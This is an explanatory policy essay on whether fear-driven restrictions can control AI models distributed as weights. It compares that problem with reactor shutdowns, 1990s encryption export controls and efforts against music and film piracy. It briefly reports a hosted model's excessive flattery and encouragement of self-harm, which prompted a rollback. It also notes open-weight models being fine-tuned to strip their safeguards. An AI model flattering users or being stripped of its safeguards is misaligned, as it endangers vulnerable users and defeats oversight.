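# Can restrictions driven by public alarm bind AI that is distributed as software and weights?

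## What changes when a dangerous product is a file?

An alarm-driven restriction is a legal limit that a government places on a technology mainly because an event or a warning has made the public or officials afraid of it, whether or not the fear is well founded. Such restrictions have shut nuclear reactors and imposed new duties on chemical plants. Governments are now considering limits on artificial intelligence for a mix of reasons. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments have both signaled plans to rein in AI models that anyone can download, and that the American government's motives include protecting investment in domestic models. Unlike a reactor, which stands in one place and cannot lawfully run without a license, an AI model is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run.

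### Reactors and chemical plants

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began on March 11, 2011. Germany's government responded within three days by suspending the country's seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every plant, according to *After Fukushima*, an account by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. An eighth reactor was already off the grid. A new law took effect on August 6. None of the eight reactors received permission to run again, and the remaining nine got closing dates.

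The German reactors had not become more dangerous that spring, and the safety review found them robust on the main points. According to the summary in *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, by the environment ministry (BMU), an ethics commission that advised the government concluded that the risks of nuclear power may not have changed but that people's perception of them had. Alarm was not the only cause of the 2011 law, though. Germany had legislated a phase-out in 2002 and loosened it only in December 2010, so the 2011 law largely restored limits that were already nine years old.

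The American response to Bhopal was milder. In 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, which killed or severely injured more than 2,000 people, according to *What is EPCRA?*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on emergency planning and public information. The law closed no plants, but it requires facilities that keep listed substances above a set quantity to help local officials plan for accidents and to report releases immediately. A further requirement that facilities draw up plans to prevent accidents dates to 1990, according to *EPA Must Strengthen Protections for Citizens* (2021), a statement by the advocacy group Coming Clean.

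Four features made rules like these enforceable. Inspectors knew where the sites were. In the nuclear case, there were few operators. OGEL's *Constitutional Court judgement re Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) lists only four companies in the industry's challenge to the 2011 law, which the court largely upheld. The inputs, such as reactor fuel or tanks of a listed chemical, were scarce or at least measurable. Finally, the state could withhold permission. BMUV's legal guide, *Constitution and Laws*, explains that German law requires a license to build, operate or even hold a stationary nuclear installation.

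The 1986 chemical act was harder to enforce because chemical facilities are far more numerous than reactors, and the act relied on reports, with no license to withdraw. It could still work because an operator cannot easily hide or move a plant. Restrictions on reactors were enforceable but still expensive. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* reported that Germany eventually agreed to pay its reactor operators 2.4 billion euros.

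### Weights, training and running a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, a developer (the organization that makes the model) feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

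When training ends, the developer has files containing the learned weights. Running the model means loading those files onto chips and computing a response to each request, which doesn't change the weights. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware that training took, although a large model still needs more than an ordinary laptop. Anyone who has the weights can also change how the model behaves by training it for a while longer on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The main expense therefore comes once, before the file exists, and everyone who later obtains the file benefits from it.

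A developer can keep a model's weights entirely to itself, host the model for others to use, or publish the weights for download. People use a hosted model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs. A model with published weights is called open-weight. Fully open source models, a smaller group, also come with training data and code. Both hosted and open-weight models are common. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion, though that count doesn't show which form the most capable models take. It also finds developers switching between the two forms from one version to the next. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, withheld GPT-3's in 2020 and published weights again in 2025.

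A developer loses the ability to withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then returned its users to an earlier version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot withdraw those copies, even if someone finds a serious problem in them.

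A hosted model is still a file, and a thief could publish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### How a file escapes the old controls

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply after release. Nuclear secrets have leaked too, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that access to weapon designs has often been insufficient to produce a weapon, because uranium remains hard to get. Model weights are also information, but they are the finished product of an expensive process that anyone who copies them can skip. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*,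 a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, likewise reports that the spread of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Scarce inputs are still a constraint, though a weaker one, because running a large model requires chips.

The copies are also identical, and they do not wear out. Closing a reactor ends its output, but when a government has one copy of a model deleted, the model's abilities remain available to everyone with another copy. Hosting sites can recognize exact duplicates, which helps enforcers a little, but holders can alter their copies. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

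A model released as a file cannot be fully recalled. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. No register of copies exists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to rescind access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models, so even the developer cannot say who has the model.

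Borders are a weak way to control AI models, as an episode in June 2026 shows. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a license to provide its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. This was an export control, a rule requiring government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). They stayed off for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, a commentary from R Street, an American think tank that opposes such measures. The official reason for the order was a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, which makes it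 a fair example of a restriction driven by alarm. The order was completely binding because the weights were on servers that one company controlled.

The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. The date is weak evidence that Z.ai was reacting to the previous day's news, because such a model takes much longer than a day to train, though an article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, called the release the market's reply. The episode illustrates the holdout problem, in which one developer outside the reach of a rule can supply everyone inside it. A country that lets its companies publish weights comes close to supplying models to every other country, whereas a country that keeps its reactors does not supply reactors to the rest.

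However, a holdout can't supply a better model than its own best, and it may not hold out forever. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Four stages at which law can act

Scholars have disagreed about which older technology AI resembles. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared it to encryption, which is also immaterial and runs on general-purpose hardware, and suggested that similar controls might be the default. In a study for the RAND research institute, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Vermeer advised caution about copying the encryption model. He thought nuclear-style governance could suit dangerous AI that takes substantial resources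 to acquire and has physical assets that officials can monitor. Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the stages of a model's life, because training a model requires buildings full of chips, but once published it is much more like any other software.

| Stage | What a rule can act on | Who must obey | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chips, data centers and the computing work they do | Chip makers and exporters, data center operators, developers | Few at the largest scale |
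| Between training and publication | Finished weights in private hands | The developer | Usually one per model; perhaps a dozen or two at the frontier |
| While the model is hosted | A running service, with its accounts, requests and updates | The developer, or a cloud company that runs the model | One or a few if the weights are private; potentially many if they are public |
| After publication | Copies and what people do with them | Download sites, businesses that build on the model, individual users | A few large sites; an unknown and very large number of holders |

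The numbers are rough. For the first stage, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares don't measure the number of firms, but they mean that two governments have jurisdiction over most of the hardware. For the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Some developers of strong models have no such framework, so the true number of developers is somewhat higher.

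The stages do not always follow one another. Some models never leave their developer's servers, and an open-weight model can run on a commercial host and thousands of private machines at the same time. Control is also weaker at the first stage than the table suggests. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a newcomer gain some of an expensive model's abilities without paying for a comparable training run. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

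### Two starting positions

One camp holds that software cannot be controlled because, once it is published, an unknown number of people must obey a restriction instead of one company. As the reporter Tony Peng summarizes the argument, in a passage quoted by MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. R Street adds that restriction does harm even where it works. In its view, the June shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models and made American ones look unreliable.

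MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disagrees. He argues that people need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them, which in practice means a platform like Hugging Face or the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These companies are chokepoints, actors that most uses of a technology must pass through, and US law reaches all of them. In his view, a ban would push a dangerous model onto the black market, alongside stolen credit cards and illicit drugs, and ordinary firms and users would avoid it there. MacCarthy concedes that hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction are a real gap and proposes cooperation with China to close it. One can also rely on intermediaries without supporting bans. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) would abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but it argues that the firms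 that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

Peng and MacCarthy both overstate their arguments. Peng's use of "only" overlooks the casual wrongdoer who gives up when the obvious download page disappears. MacCarthy writes that bad actors "would have to" use a major platform or cloud service, which is untrue of anyone with a saved copy and suitable hardware. Peng is thinking of determined users abroad, and MacCarthy mostly of ordinary companies and customers at home. A ban could fail against the determined users but work on the companies and customers, and its value would then depend on which group could do the harm that people fear.

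## Did export controls keep strong encryption from spreading?

The United States spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Like model weights, encryption software is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Copies of strong encryption software left the country almost as soon as Americans published it, and the government could not keep it from determined users. But ordinary people abroad kept using weak encryption for years because American companies obeyed the law and shipped them nothing better.

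### Why officials treated encryption as a weapon

Until late 1996 the State Department controlled exports of encryption through the Munitions List, the American list of military goods. The list covered encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Companies needed a license to sell stronger products abroad, but Americans could use encryption of any strength at home.

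The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, stood to lose the ability to read much foreign traffic if strong encryption became common. The FBI feared that encryption would make wiretapped communications unintelligible. Its director, Louis Freeh, told senators in 1997 that Ramzi Yousef, the organizer of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had kept encrypted files on his laptop about a plot to blow up American airliners. The controls dated from the Cold War, so the fear of terrorists explains only why officials defended them. Mostly officials held this fear. Software companies and civil liberties groups fought the controls throughout.

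The argument depended on the length of keys. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Forty bits allow 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion, while 128 bits allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who knows no shortcut can try every key and will find the right one, on average, about halfway through. A computer fast enough to try all the 40-bit keys in one second would need about 10 billion billion years to try all the 128-bit keys. An attacker with enough money and fast enough machines can therefore break a 40-bit key, but in practice cannot break a 128-bit key unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher itself.

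### From PGP to the rules of 2000

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which encrypted email and files. A bill then before the Senate urged communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before it could pass. Supporters put the program on bulletin boards and the internet, and it soon reached other countries. The first version used a weak home-made cipher. Volunteers outside the United States helped write the second version, which was released in 1992 and used 128-bit keys.

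The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether Zimmermann had exported munitions without a license. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. Zimmermann was under investigation for three years, but this took no copies of PGP out of circulation, and the software kept spreading during that time.

The Clinton administration meanwhile tried to offer the public a form of encryption that the government could open. The NSA designed the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, to encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Each chip also had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority could request both halves, using a block of identifying data that the chip attached to every call to find the right ones.

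Use of Clipper was voluntary, and few people outside government adopted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could also block the government's access to their keys. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the identifying data, so a user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted a false one. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't use the false data to find the key. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want a telephone when the US government held a copy of its key, and by 1996 the plan had failed.

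Export rules had far more effect on companies that sold software under their own names. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and an "export-grade" version for everyone else. The export version also generated a 128-bit key but sent 88 bits of it unencrypted, so only 40 remained secret. Americans had to show they qualified before they could download the strong version, and many settled for the weak one.

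Export-grade 40-bit keys were soon broken. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the key to a single test message from Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Later that month volunteers working together over the internet broke another test message in less than 32 hours. Moving to 56-bit keys multiplied the work by 65,536, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

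PGP's supporters also found a lawful way around the controls, which was to print the program's source code, its human-readable text, in books. MIT Press published one in 1995. The government was reluctant to treat a book as a weapon, and the 1996 rules explicitly exempted printed source code. In 1997, supporters took printed volumes of a newer version to Europe, where more than 70 volunteers scanned and corrected about 6,000 pages and rebuilt the working program. Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, were arguing in court that source code in electronic form was speech too.

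The government relaxed its export controls in steps. In late 1996 it moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Manufacturers could now export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for building "recovery" features, which would let an authorized third party obtain the key. They could export products that already had such features at any key length after a single review, but few customers wanted those products. In September 1999 the administration announced a much simpler system, and the rules followed on January 14, 2000. According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the rules were based on a review of products before sale, reports after export, and a license process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern". Browser makers could now ship strong encryption to ordinary customers in most of the world.

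### Failure or delay?

The best evidence that the controls failed is a count of foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of the world market that a George Washington University team conducted while Congress was debating the rules. The team found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of these used strong ciphers, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) describe the count of 805 as the starting point for their own survey, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. On its page about the 1999 project, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, George Washington University says the findings "arguably" led to changes in the export rules.

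The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, called export controls futile at best because anyone abroad could download the source code of most popular strong ciphers free from sites beyond the reach of US law. Cato was right about availability, but supporters of the controls replied that American encryption was better. They could cite a Commerce Department report that rated it superior overall. Outsiders could not check that claim, because the report relied on a classified survey of 28 products and officials had blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in the public copies.

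However, strong encryption could be widely available without being widely used. A count of 805 products gives a little-known Swiss program the same weight as a browser on millions of computers. By 1999 strong encryption had been free for seven years, but most people still didn't use it. That year the researchers Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes each to send signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only a third succeeded.

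The controls arguably succeeded in part. They could not control everyone who had a copy of PGP, but they restricted Netscape and Microsoft, and through them affected a very large number of people who never changed their computers' settings. Browsers exported from the United States with a 40-bit limit made foreign web traffic easier to decrypt for anyone collecting it in bulk. Breaking one message still took work in 1995, but an intelligence agency could afford much more hardware than Doligez had borrowed.

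It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the controls. Encryption slowed down the computers of the time, many customers didn't ask for it, and a patent restricted the use of RSA, one of the main methods for exchanging keys, in the United States until September 2000. But the export rules, unlike these other factors, explain why one company would ship a browser with strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad, and they probably kept encryption abroad weak by default for several years.

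If the controls were aimed at terrorists, they mainly delayed the wrong people. Yousef was already using encryption, and a careful criminal could install PGP. Ordinary customers were the most likely to stay with a 40-bit browser, along with the foreign businesses and officials who used the same products. The NSA considered some of those businesses and officials legitimate targets, so the controls made more sense as an intelligence policy than as a defense against terrorism. Whether such a delay justifies a rule that some people can get around depends on what a government does with the time.

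### The weak keys that stayed behind

The controls also caused harm that nobody had planned for. When a browser opens a secure connection, it first negotiates an encryption method with the server. Engineers built export-grade options into that negotiation in the 1990s, and many servers kept offering them long after the law stopped requiring them.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on those leftovers. Someone between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits. (RSA keys must be much longer than the keys described above because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every possible key.) About a quarter of secure web servers would still supply such a key, and faulty software in several major browsers accepted it even though the browser hadn't requested it. An attacker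 could factor the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's public website was among those at risk.

Two months later another team described Logjam, which used the same trick against Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a shared secret. The old export limit for Diffie-Hellman was also 512 bits. Many servers relied on the same few prime numbers, so the researchers could do about a week of computation once for each prime and then break individual connections in roughly a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

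Programming errors and neglect were partly to blame, since anyone could have removed the old weak encryption options after 2000. But those options existed only because American law had required weaker encryption in exported products. By 2015 attackers could exploit them for the price of a dinner, which endangered Americans as much as anyone else.

### The British order to Apple

Since the 1990s, people have moved much of their data from their own computers to servers run by a few large companies. A government that wants access to that data no longer has to control software at the border, because it can order the companies to help. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, for example, allows the government to issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators.

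In January 2025, Apple received a secret British notice demanding a way into encrypted iCloud data worldwide, according to a Washington Post report recounted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of commentary on the case. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of what its customers store in iCloud, including phone backups, and can hand over the content when it receives a lawful request. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature creates and keeps the keys on customers' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to.

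In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain rather than build a way in. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, this appears to be how Apple complied with the notice. New British customers could no longer turn the feature on. Apple could not switch it off remotely for those who already had it, so it said it would give them a period to disable it themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. Some types of data stay encrypted with keys that only the customer holds, whichever setting the customer chooses.

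The demand angered American officials. President Trump compared it to something you hear about with China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. Britain reportedly renewed the demand in October 2025. In July 2026, Apple filed a new complaint with the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain British national security cases. Two civil liberties groups, Privacy International and Liberty, also pursued their own case.

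The British government refused for almost two years to say whether the notice existed. It told the tribunal that even confirming the notice would damage national security. In their judgment of November 19, the judges rejected that argument and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They have not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

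Within weeks, Britain got one company to make a change that 1990s export law could never have imposed on users of PGP. A government spokesperson defended the order by pointing out that judges can already authorize access to a criminal's home, car or parcels. Apple was an ideal target for enforcement because it has a large business in Britain and controls the service. But the order has had little effect outside Britain, and a British customer can still encrypt a file with other software before uploading it. Officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that the state had access. If they were right, the order is useful even though it is easy to avoid. No public figures on criminals' behavior since February 2025 show whether they were.

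### The NSA's request to AI developers

In 2026 encryption again alarmed the American government, this time because AI might help to break it. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

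The government asked the companies to pause. VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all of them had, but anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, said that all three had. In that account, Anthropic had held back such work since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering broader rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users could do, and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

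Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They did not announce a pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

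The request came when control was much easier than it had been under the export rules of the 1990s. A few American companies held the findings and the unreleased models and were willing to cooperate, and nobody had published anything that others could copy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, even said that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed. But as the companies point out, the weaknesses have always been in the mathematics itself. Keeping quiet about them gives other researchers less to go on, but it can't stop them from making the same discovery.

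Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, objects to slowing the research because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to repair systems, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point doesn't depend on her business. The two companies' joint statement cites her with approval, which would be odd if they had willingly stopped their own research.

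The timing supports Goldwasser's position. One of the sources in the Reuters story said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese developer would still have to look for the weaknesses and use the computing power needed to find them, so the 90-day estimate doesn't predict when it would succeed. Defenders, however, need more than 90 days. They have to replace the vulnerable systems with "post-quantum" encryption, which rests on different mathematics, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

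## Did lawsuits and blocking reduce file sharing?

American record labels sued Napster, the first popular service for sharing music files, in December 1999. Over the next 25 years, music and film companies sued the makers of file-sharing software, its users and their internet providers. They also persuaded courts in many countries to order internet providers to block pirate sites. Some of these measures measurably reduced piracy, but none came close to ending it, and most of the studies tracked the effects for only a few months.

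These restrictions came much more from an industry protecting its income than from public fear. Tens of millions of people used Napster, and hardly any of them were afraid of it. Restrictions driven by alarm may work better, because people who fear a technology may accept rules that music fans resented. But the labels had money and a permanent reason to keep suing, while public alarm can fade in a year or two. The labels could also profit from a rule that most pirates ignored, because those who stopped pirating might buy music instead.

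### What each network left for a court to close

Napster let people copy songs directly from one another's computers. Its servers stored only a central index of which user had which song, and every search used it. In March 2001 a federal court ordered the company to block copyrighted songs. Its filters could not catch them all, and in July it shut the service down. Millions of people still had the program and the songs, but without the index they could not use the program to find songs on other people's computers.

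Grokster and Kazaa worked without a central index. Users' computers, if fast enough, temporarily kept lists of the files on nearby machines and answered searches. The companies gave away the software and sold advertising. A federal judge observed in 2003 that if Grokster closed its doors, its users could go on sharing files with little or no interruption. Two years later the Supreme Court held that a jury could find Grokster liable because it had promoted its software as a tool for infringing copyright. Grokster closed in November 2005, and Kazaa's owner agreed the next year to pay the labels and studios more than $100 million. The rulings ended the businesses but could not remove the software from users' computers.

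BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, split the work of sharing a file among separate parties. The software breaks a file into small pieces, and users share the pieces they have while downloading the rest. A user first gets a small "torrent" file describing the pieces from a search site such as The Pirate Bay. A server called a tracker then sends the user's computer a list of others who have them. Neither the search site nor the tracker holds the film or song itself. A court could order either one closed, but many people in many countries ran them, and later versions of the software could find other users without a tracker. Search sites were also easy to rebuild because they stored so little. Swedish police seized The Pirate Bay's servers in May 2006, and the site was back within days.

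Users also wanted convenience, so piracy did not always move toward designs that were harder to shut down. Cyberlockers are sites that store files on their own servers, so downloading from them is as simple as any other download, and "link sites" help people find the files. Megaupload, the best-known cyberlocker, held more than 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of mostly pirated material when American prosecutors shut it down in January 2012.

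### Suing and warning users

Because there was no index to shut down, the labels targeted individuals. Starting in September 2003, their American trade group, the RIAA, took legal action against about 35,000 people. Most of them settled for a few thousand dollars, including the mother of a 12-year-old girl in New York. Joel Tenenbaum, a student, went to trial and lost, and the jury ordered him to pay $675,000 for sharing 30 songs.

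An earlier study, summarized in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), found that people shared fewer infringing files after well-publicized legal threats, although most of the material remained available. In December 2008, the record labels announced that they would stop suing people in large numbers. The lawsuits were expensive and had made the labels very unpopular, and file sharing was still common.

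Under a 2009 French law known as HADOPI, after the agency that enforced it, an account holder whose internet connection was used for piracy would be warned first by email and then by registered letter. After a third offense within a year, a judge could suspend the account for up to a month. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes music sales in France with those in five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the same trend as sales in the other countries until March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and French Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped. Over the next two years, French sales averaged 22–25% above the level predicted from the trend in the other countries.

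The agency sent no warnings until September 2010 and had punished nobody by the end of the study, so publicity about the law seems to have changed people's behavior long before anyone enforced it. Sales of rap and hip-hop, which French listeners pirated most, rose by about 30%, compared with 7% for classical, jazz, folk and Christian music. We would expect this if pirates had started paying, but the estimates for each genre are too imprecise to prove it. Danaher and colleagues put the extra iTunes revenue at 13.8 million euros a year, slightly more than the roughly 12 million euros the agency cost to run, though they had no figures for films or other shops. IFPI, the music industry's international trade body, paid Danaher to present the results. France abolished the suspension penalty in 2013.

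Sweden's IPRED law, in force from April 2009, let copyright owners ask a court to identify the person behind an internet address. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) used Norway and Finland for comparison and estimated that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. After that the effects almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. Swedes had apparently reacted to a new risk, then learned that it was small. The French agency did eventually start sending its warnings, which may be why sales held up for longer in France.

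Film sales responded less than music sales. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang 2010), an earlier version of the Swedish study, found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs. A later study of warning laws in six countries found no increase in box office revenue.

### Closing sites and blocking them

Authorities can seize a pirate site's servers, if they can reach them, or order internet providers to block the site. Blocking needs no help from the country where the site is located, but it leaves the site running for everyone else. Users can also get around a block easily by going to another pirate site or a copy of the blocked one, or by using a VPN, which makes them appear to be in a different country.

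The results seem to conflict because the actions took away different things. The table draws mainly on the review and new estimates by Danaher and colleagues and, for Brazil, on *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025).

| Action | Did it remove the files? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Germany closes the link site Kino.to, 2011 | No | More piracy on other sites, new link sites, no increase in legal viewing |
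| US closes Megaupload, 2012 | Yes | Digital revenue from Hollywood films up 6.5–8.5% |
| Dutch providers block The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No | No lasting fall in piracy |
| British providers block The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No | More visits to other torrent sites and VPNs, no lasting increase in legal viewing |
| British providers block 19 more sites, 2013 | No | Visits to paid streaming sites up 8% among people who had used the blocked sites |
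| British providers block 53 more sites, 2014 | No | Visits to paid streaming sites up 7–12% among people who had used the blocked sites |
| Brazil closes the link site MegafilmesHD, 2015 | No | Among its users, visits to similar pirate sites up 20% and to Netflix up 6% |

The British figures come from panels of volunteers whose computers recorded the sites they visited. Danaher and colleagues compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. After the blocks, Netflix use rose most among the frequent users, which Netflix's general growth would not explain. Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80–95% in all three rounds, and the disagreement is only about where those visitors went.

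Someone who knows three pirate sites loses little when one of them disappears. If all three disappear, that person has to find a fourth, learn how to use it and risk installing a virus. The 2013 data support this explanation. Visits to unblocked cyberlockers also fell, because the blocked sites included link sites that pointed to them, which made their files harder to find. Visits to unblocked torrent sites did not fall, though they should have if the blocks had made people afraid of punishment.

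The number of sites cannot be the whole explanation, because Brazil closed only one, MegafilmesHD, and Netflix still gained. MegafilmesHD may have been hard to replace because it had a simple Portuguese interface and about 150,000 links, mostly to films and shows in Portuguese or with Portuguese subtitles or dubbing. British users also had fewer legal alternatives in 2012 than later, since Netflix had launched in Britain only four months before the first block.

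These gains may not have lasted. The British study covers only three months after each round of blocking, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have gradually found new pirate sites. Their research center also receives unconditional gifts from the American film industry's trade association. However, the same team reported that the first British block failed, a finding the film industry would not have welcomed.

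A separate Dutch team reached the same conclusion about the block on The Pirate Bay. *Baywatch* (Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, 2014) combined a consumer survey with monitoring of BitTorrent traffic. A small group of respondents said they had cut back or stopped, but the share of the population downloading from illegal sources did not change. Joost Poort told TorrentFreak (2014), a news site about file sharing, that the block had "little to no effect". A Dutch appeals court relied on the findings when it lifted the block in January 2014.

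The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2015 that the appeals court had used the wrong test, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *To block or not to block* (2015) explains. The Supreme Court cited a European ruling that a block doesn't have to stop everyone, as long as it makes access difficult and seriously discourages people from trying. European judges can therefore order a block even if they know determined users will get around it.

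### Did cheap streaming do more?

The rival explanation to lawsuits and blocking for any decline in piracy is that companies began to sell people what they wanted at a reasonable price. The timing fits, at least for music. Worldwide sales of recorded music fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, a decade in which the labels shut down Napster, won their case against Grokster and sued thousands of their own customers. Sales recovered only after subscription services such as Spotify became popular. By 2024 they had reached $29.6 billion, according to IFPI, and streaming accounted for more than two thirds of that.

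When the American broadcaster NBC took its programs off iTunes in December 2007, piracy of those programs rose by about 11%. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015), in an earlier version of the British blocking study, cite this finding and similar research on the streaming service Hulu as evidence that convenient legal sources draw people away from piracy.

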